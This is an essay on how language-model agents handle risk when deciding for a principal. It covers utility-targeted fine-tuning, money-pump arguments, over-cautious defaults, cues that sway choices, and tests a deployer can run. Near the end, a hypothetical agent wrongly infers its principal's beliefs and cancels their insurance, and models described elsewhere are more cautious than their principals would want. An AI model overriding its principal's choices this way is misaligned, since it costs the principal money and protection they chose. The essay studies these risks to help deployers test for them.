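| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.355 | 0.948 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.587 | 0.800 |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% intervals of the estimates. Their standard errors put both targets just outside, but the misses are too small to matter to an investor. The change in consistency matters more. The original model scored 0.920 on the check with an irrelevant third option. Training on the risk target alone made the model's choices depend much more on that option, so Buchanan and Foster had to add penalties for this and other inconsistencies. Even with the penalties, the model with the higher target remained less consistent than the original. Both targets were also below the original β, so the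 experiment did not test whether the method could make this model more cautious.

They tested the model on pairs of portfolios it had not seen in training, but the task was the same. They leave open whether such preferences persist in other economic settings or when a model reasons at length. It is equally important to test different wording, because presenting the portfolios as a compact list had already moved the untrained model's β about as far as the training did. A trained attitude would have to survive that change to count as a property of the model.

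Wang and colleagues tested transfer more widely by training all six of their models to imitate six utility functions, including cautious, risk-seeking and loss-averse ones. The more successful of their two training methods rewarded the model for preferring the target function's choice to the alternative. After this training, the models' choices on new lotteries matched the target function's 85% to 98% of the time. With four options instead of two, they matched 71% to 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

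The effect was smaller outside lotteries. Training towards a strongly risk-seeking target raised scores on the finance questionnaire by 2.6 to 5.4 points. For most models, playing an aggressive investor raised them much more. Training towards logarithmic utility, a moderately cautious target, lowered scores by at most 1.6 points. On another questionnaire, Qwen2.5 7B trained towards the risk-seeking target became more willing to take financial risks, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less.

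These experiments also cover only part of the theories. The loss-averse target counted amounts below $500 as losses and weighted them by 2.25, but it did not distort probabilities. Neither fine-tuning study trained a model towards a particular probability weighting function, and none of the fine-tuning or steering studies included bets with unknown odds. It is therefore unknown whether these methods could give a model a chosen attitude to rare events or to ambiguity.

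## What this means for delegating decisions

Anyone training an agent towards a particular attitude to risk must first decide which attitude it should have. If expected utility is the standard of rational choice, probability weighting and ambiguity aversion are faults, and an agent that shows them will serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) badly. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether they are faults. Even if they are, removing them would not be enough, because a perfectly coherent agent can still take risks its principal would refuse.

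### Abandoning a plan halfway

The main argument against these departures concerns choices made in stages. Suppose an agent has the usual common-ratio preferences. It prefers 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Now it enters a game that has a 75% chance of ending with nothing. Otherwise, it reaches a second stage, where it chooses between the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000.

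At the start, planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000 and planning to play safe gives a 25% chance of 3,000, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second stage, it has to choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and it now prefers the sure amount. It abandons its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened, since the plan was made for this choice.

The change of mind can cost the agent money. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve and linear utility, an agent holding the 80% gamble values it at 2,430, so it will pay up to 570 to swap it for the sure 3,000. If the swap costs 500, the agent ends up with 2,500. It would have received 3,000 in the same circumstances if it had planned to take the sure amount from the start.

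An agent that looks ahead avoids this loss but can still lose money in another way. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a money pump that works even when the agent knows the whole game in advance. The agent foresees that it will take the sure amount at the second stage. Entering the game without a commitment is therefore worth only 872 to it, the same as a 25% chance of 3,000, while a binding commitment to gamble is worth 1,043. The agent will pay up to 171 at the start to remove the later choice. If the fee is 100, it ends up with the same gamble it could have had for free, minus 100 whatever happens.

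The same preferences can lead an agent to reject free information. Suppose the agent can choose now or wait until it learns whether the game will continue. If it waits, it will take the sure amount, which it values today at 872. It values choosing the gamble now at 1,043, so it would rather not find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the rejection of free information among the standard worries about theories that give up independence. Rejecting free information would be a serious flaw in an agent whose job includes research.

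Gustafsson's argument also covers ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's three-colour problem, people usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Suppose an agent with these preferences gets the bet on "red or yellow" if a fair coin lands heads and the bet on black if it lands tails. Before the toss, its chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. After the toss, it will pay to swap its bet for the one it prefers. But swapping in both cases leaves its overall chance of winning at exactly 50%, so it pays without improving its chances. If it foresees this, it will pay a smaller fee before the toss to prevent the swaps. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, calls decisions in stages one of the main challenges for models of ambiguity.

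### Sticking to the plan

One reply is that the agent should do what it planned, which philosophers call resolute choice. An agent that gambles at the second stage because it decided to at the start pays no fees and keeps its preferences.

Gustafsson objects that the reply fails on every interpretation. If the agent still prefers the sure amount when it reaches the second stage, then sticking to the plan means acting against its preference. If adopting the plan changes the preference, then the original preferences needed changing, which is the argument's conclusion. And if adopting the plan makes it impossible to deviate, the agent has used an option that the original game did not include.

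The last objection matters less in practice, because a deployer can often write a plan into an agent's instructions or withhold the permissions the agent would need to depart from it. As Gustafsson points out, this changes the decision problem, but it also protects the principal's money. The danger is greater for agents that negotiate or trade freely, because anyone can test a publicly available model to learn its preferences and then design offers that exploit them.

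*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that the lost money does not prove that the agent's preferences are irrational, whether the agent values the chances themselves or only outcomes. If it values the chances themselves, certainty is worth something to it in addition to the money. It then takes the best prospect still available at each stage, and nobody can show that it has failed by its own standards. If it values only outcomes, its attitude to gambles is just a means of getting good outcomes, and paying needless fees is a failure. But it can avoid those fees by keeping to its plan, without adopting expected utility.

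The second case matters more for delegated decisions. A principal usually wants an agent for the results and will regard the fees as a loss, even if paying them could be justified philosophically. The principal needs an agent that actually keeps to its plans, and the experiments with single lotteries do not test this.

### Caution as a reasonable attitude

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends rank-dependent choice as rational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, uses the rank-dependent formula with a function r in place of the weighting function w, but she interprets r as the chooser's own decision about how much to count benefits that arrive only in the better cases. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, a 50% chance of 20 is worth a quarter of 20, or 5.

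The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the appeal of rank-dependent theories with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can explain their shared preference only by assuming that both value the second cup less than the first, which is false of the drinker who would enjoy both cups equally.

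Expected utility theory also has trouble explaining moderate caution about small bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility chooser who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. A risk-weighted chooser with linear utility and r(½) = 0.45 also refuses the small bet, but accepts the larger one once the prize exceeds about $1,222.

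Ambiguity aversion has a similar defence, as prudence about one's own estimates. Ellsberg proposed a rule that the encyclopedia gives in this form:

value = ϱ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ϱ) × (lowest expected utility on any plausible estimate)

Here ϱ measures confidence in the best estimate. An agent might be choosing between its current supplier, which is known to deliver on time 90% of the time, and a new one. Its best estimate for the new supplier is 95%, but the figure could be as low as 70%. With ϱ = 0.5, the new supplier scores 82.5%, so the agent stays with the current one. It loses five percentage points of reliability if its best estimate is right and avoids losing 20 if the worst case is true. Other philosophers reply that ambiguity aversion has no good practical justification, and the coin toss argument also counts against it.

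These defences apply only to attitudes that someone holds on reflection. They don't justify a weighting curve that comes from random errors, or a preference for known odds that a model has copied from a textbook. Although caution can be reasonable, an agent is entitled to be cautious with someone else's money only if the principal would accept that attitude.

### Coherence and fit

Deployers therefore need to judge both an agent's coherence and its fit with its principal. An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent enough that nobody can exploit them, and it fits its principal if it takes the risks the principal would want it to take. Coherence protects the principal from certain losses. Buchanan and Foster point out that if an agent's preferences run in a circle, a counterparty can lead it through a series of trades that extracts wealth from the principal.

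An agent can choose coherently and still make decisions that don't suit the principal. For example, a principal with savings of $100,000 and logarithmic utility might delegate to an agent that maximises expected value. If the agent is offered an even chance of winning $60,000 or losing $50,000, it accepts, because the average gain is $5,000. That choice is coherent, but for the principal the bet is as bad as losing about $10,600 for certain.

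The principal could try to prevent this by stating their preferences, but nobody can do that in advance for every decision an agent might face. Buchanan and Foster argue that when goals conflict and the instructions don't cover the case, no choice is correct in the abstract, so the model's default attitude determines the choice. Because defaults differ between developers, two people who give the same instructions to different models may end up with different portfolios.

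A model can also be too cautious for the person delegating to it. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a risk-neutral fund manager who lets a model invest a small sum as a trial and then hands over the whole portfolio. Because several current models require larger risk premiums at higher stakes, the manager could lose millions in expected returns even though the model did not act cautiously in the trial.

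### How caution adds up

An agent may make the same kind of choice hundreds of times, so being slightly too cautious each time can substantially reduce its total payoff. When choosing for a person, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 valued a 50% chance of 20 at slightly less than 8, so they would tend to take a sure 8 instead. The table compares an agent that always takes the sure 8 with one that always gambles, when the gambles are independent.

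| Number of choices | Total from playing safe | Average total from gambling | Chance that gambling pays less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 17% |
| 100 | 800 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

Over 100 choices, gambling pays less than 800 only if the agent wins fewer than 40 times. The cautious agent gives up a fifth of the average return to avoid that risk, which is less than 2%.

Even a principal who shares the agent's caution about a single gamble may want it to adopt a policy for a series of gambles rather than judge each one separately. A risk-weighted chooser with r(p) = p² values one gamble at 5 and so prefers a sure 8. But the same chooser values a series of 100 such gambles at about 944, compared with 800 for taking the sure 8 every time. An agent that judges each gamble separately will take the sure 8 every time, and so do worse by its principal's own standard.

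The opposite holds when losses can be ruinous. If a decision has a 1% chance of bankrupting the principal, an agent that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of bankrupting them. Repetition also stops helping when each bet puts the whole fortune at stake. Suppose every round has an even chance of increasing the principal's wealth by 50% or reducing it by 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, reaching about 131 times the starting amount after 100 rounds. But a few enormous fortunes account for that average. The median result is about 0.5% of the starting amount, and the principal ends up poorer 86% of the time.

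Correlation between bets has a similar effect. If 100 copies of a model all bet on the same coin toss, the total is either 2,000 or nothing. The average is still 1,000, but the chance of getting less than 800 is now 50%. Even a weak correlation spreads out the possible totals considerably. The standard deviation of the total is 100 when the gambles are independent, and 330 when the correlation between each pair is just 0.1.

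Copies of one model are likely to make correlated choices, because they share the same training and often see the same information. Buchanan and Foster note that when many people delegate choices in the same market, a model's attitude to risk affects not only each user but also how the market allocates resources. So a level of caution that is wasteful for one small investor could be sensible for a developer whose model advises millions of them.

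### Do lottery answers predict conduct?

All of this assumes that a model's responses to lotteries predict what it does as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed, and two experiments from 2026 give reasons to take the warning seriously.

#### Preferences that did not motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The answers were coherent enough that a utility scale fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94% of the others on average.

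The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

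The models' preferences did not appear to work as incentives for better writing. Essays written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is no better than chance. A larger gap in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing.

The models were able to write better, since their text won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plain appeal to the importance of doing well. When success was tied to a harmful cause, the models wrote worse, and their text won only 40.5% of comparisons against text from a prompt with no cause. So the models responded to the stakes in some cases, but not to their own measured preferences.

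The result is strong evidence that a coherent set of choices does not prove a model has goals it will pursue elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about delegated risk-taking, because the preferences did not concern gambles and the outcome was the quality of a text. An agent that manages investments mostly makes choices, which is much closer to what the lottery experiments measured. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study that found a similar difference between choices and performance, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations but had little or no consistent effect on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models.

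#### Good estimates and bad choices

In the investment experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, the eight GPT models had to choose six times in a row between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The model wasn't told which kind it had, but it saw the stock's payoff after every round and could work out how likely the stock was to be good.

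If q is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10q − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only if q is above 0.8. After a single $10 payoff, q is 0.75 and the stock is worth $2.50, so a chooser who maximises expected value still takes the bond. After two such payoffs in a row, q is 0.9 and the stock is worth $4.

Before each choice, the models looked at a picture, such as a happy investor or a defeated sports team, and described what it brought to mind. They bought the stock more often after cheerful pictures, even though they had been told that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment. The reported difference between the gloomiest and most cheerful tenths of pictures is 16.8 percentage points, but the study's estimate of 1.68 points per step gives about 15 points for the nine steps between them.

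The photographs hardly changed the models' estimates of q, and the models would have earned more by following those estimates. A fixed attitude to risk could explain why a model buys the stock at a probability below or above 0.8, but not why a photograph changes its choice while barely changing its estimate.

The models had to answer with one word, "stock" or "bond", so they could not write out the calculation, which may explain part of the gap between their estimates and their choices. The GPT-5 models were less affected than the older ones. But instructing the models to base the choice only on the stated probability did not close the gap, so a deployer cannot rely on such an instruction alone.

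Training material had similar effects. GPT-4o mini bought the stock 51% of the time after further training on invented positive restaurant reviews, and 42% after training on invented negative ones. Cues like these could also make agents' errors correlated. Errors may cancel out across the market if each user supplies different irrelevant details, but if thousands of users share an interface that shows the same cheerful picture, their agents may all become more likely to buy the stock at once.

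### When the agent guesses what its principal wants

A model that makes decisions for someone often has to predict what that person would choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared such predictions with people's actual answers to 9,831 choices between gambles. The paper tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so its results describe older models.

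Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict people's choices. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the higher expected value and 0.61 with people's choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

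Some of the mismatch arises because a model that predicts the same choice every time cannot match a group that splits 60 to 40, even if it correctly predicts the majority's choice. But asking the models to predict the percentage directly gave similar results.

When the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, they also assumed that people are more rational than they are. People tend to make the same assumption about others. In a separate task with 47 observed choices, GPT-4o's inferences about what someone liked had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences. A principal who checks an agent's reasoning about someone else may therefore find it convincing and miss the error.

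Suppose a principal with a typical human probability weighting curve pays $169 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $1,000. An agent that assumes people maximise expected value could conclude that the principal believes the risk is about 17%. It might then cancel the policy to correct this apparent error, even though the principal knew the odds and still wanted the insurance.

Not all newer models make this assumption. Mikaelson and colleagues found that several were more cautious when they chose for a person. But an agent that expects the average person to be cautious may misjudge the person it is choosing for, who could be bolder than average or want caution only with retirement savings.

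### What a deployer can test beforehand

The most reliable approach is to ask the agent and the principal the same questions, about decisions like those the agent will make. Published lottery results can help you choose a model, but they leave out much of what matters for a particular job. The table lists tests that would fill the largest gaps.

| What to test | How to test it | What should cause concern |
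|---|---|---|
| Small probabilities | Ask for the highest price worth paying to insure against a 1% and a 0.1% chance of a serious loss | The agent pays far more or far less than the principal would |
| Unknown odds | Compare an option with uncertain odds with one whose known odds gradually get worse, and repeat with the winning and losing events exchanged | The agent gives up more than the principal would to avoid the unknown |
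| Real stakes | Use the full amounts, tools and records of the actual job in a simulation | The agent's attitude differs from the one it showed in a small trial |
| Rewordings | Change the order, the language and the irrelevant details, and describe the same odds as chances of success and of failure | The choice changes although the decision is the same |

Each question needs to be asked repeatedly in every wording. If an agent answers 50 times and splits about evenly between the safe and risky options, the margin of error on its share of safe choices is still about 14 percentage points.

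Deployers should also test sequences of decisions. They can ask the agent for a plan at the start of a two-stage problem, then offer it the chance to change the plan for a fee at the second stage. They can also ask it to choose a policy for 100 similar decisions, then present the decisions one at a time. If the answers differ, the deployer needs to tell the agent whether to judge each decision separately or as part of the whole.

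Mikaelson and colleagues suggest summarising a model's behaviour by its average caution, how much that caution varies between fields, and how abruptly it switches from the gamble to the sure amount. Low average caution doesn't make a model a safe choice if the agent will work in the one field where its attitude differs. An agent that switches abruptly is easier to predict, but a small error in an estimated payoff can reverse its decision. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several tests, while most of the other models switched abruptly.

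If no model matches the principal closely enough, the deployer can fine-tune one to match better and repeat the tests in new wordings. For rare decisions with large or irreversible losses, it may be easier to have the agent list the options, with their chances of both success and failure, and let the principal choose.
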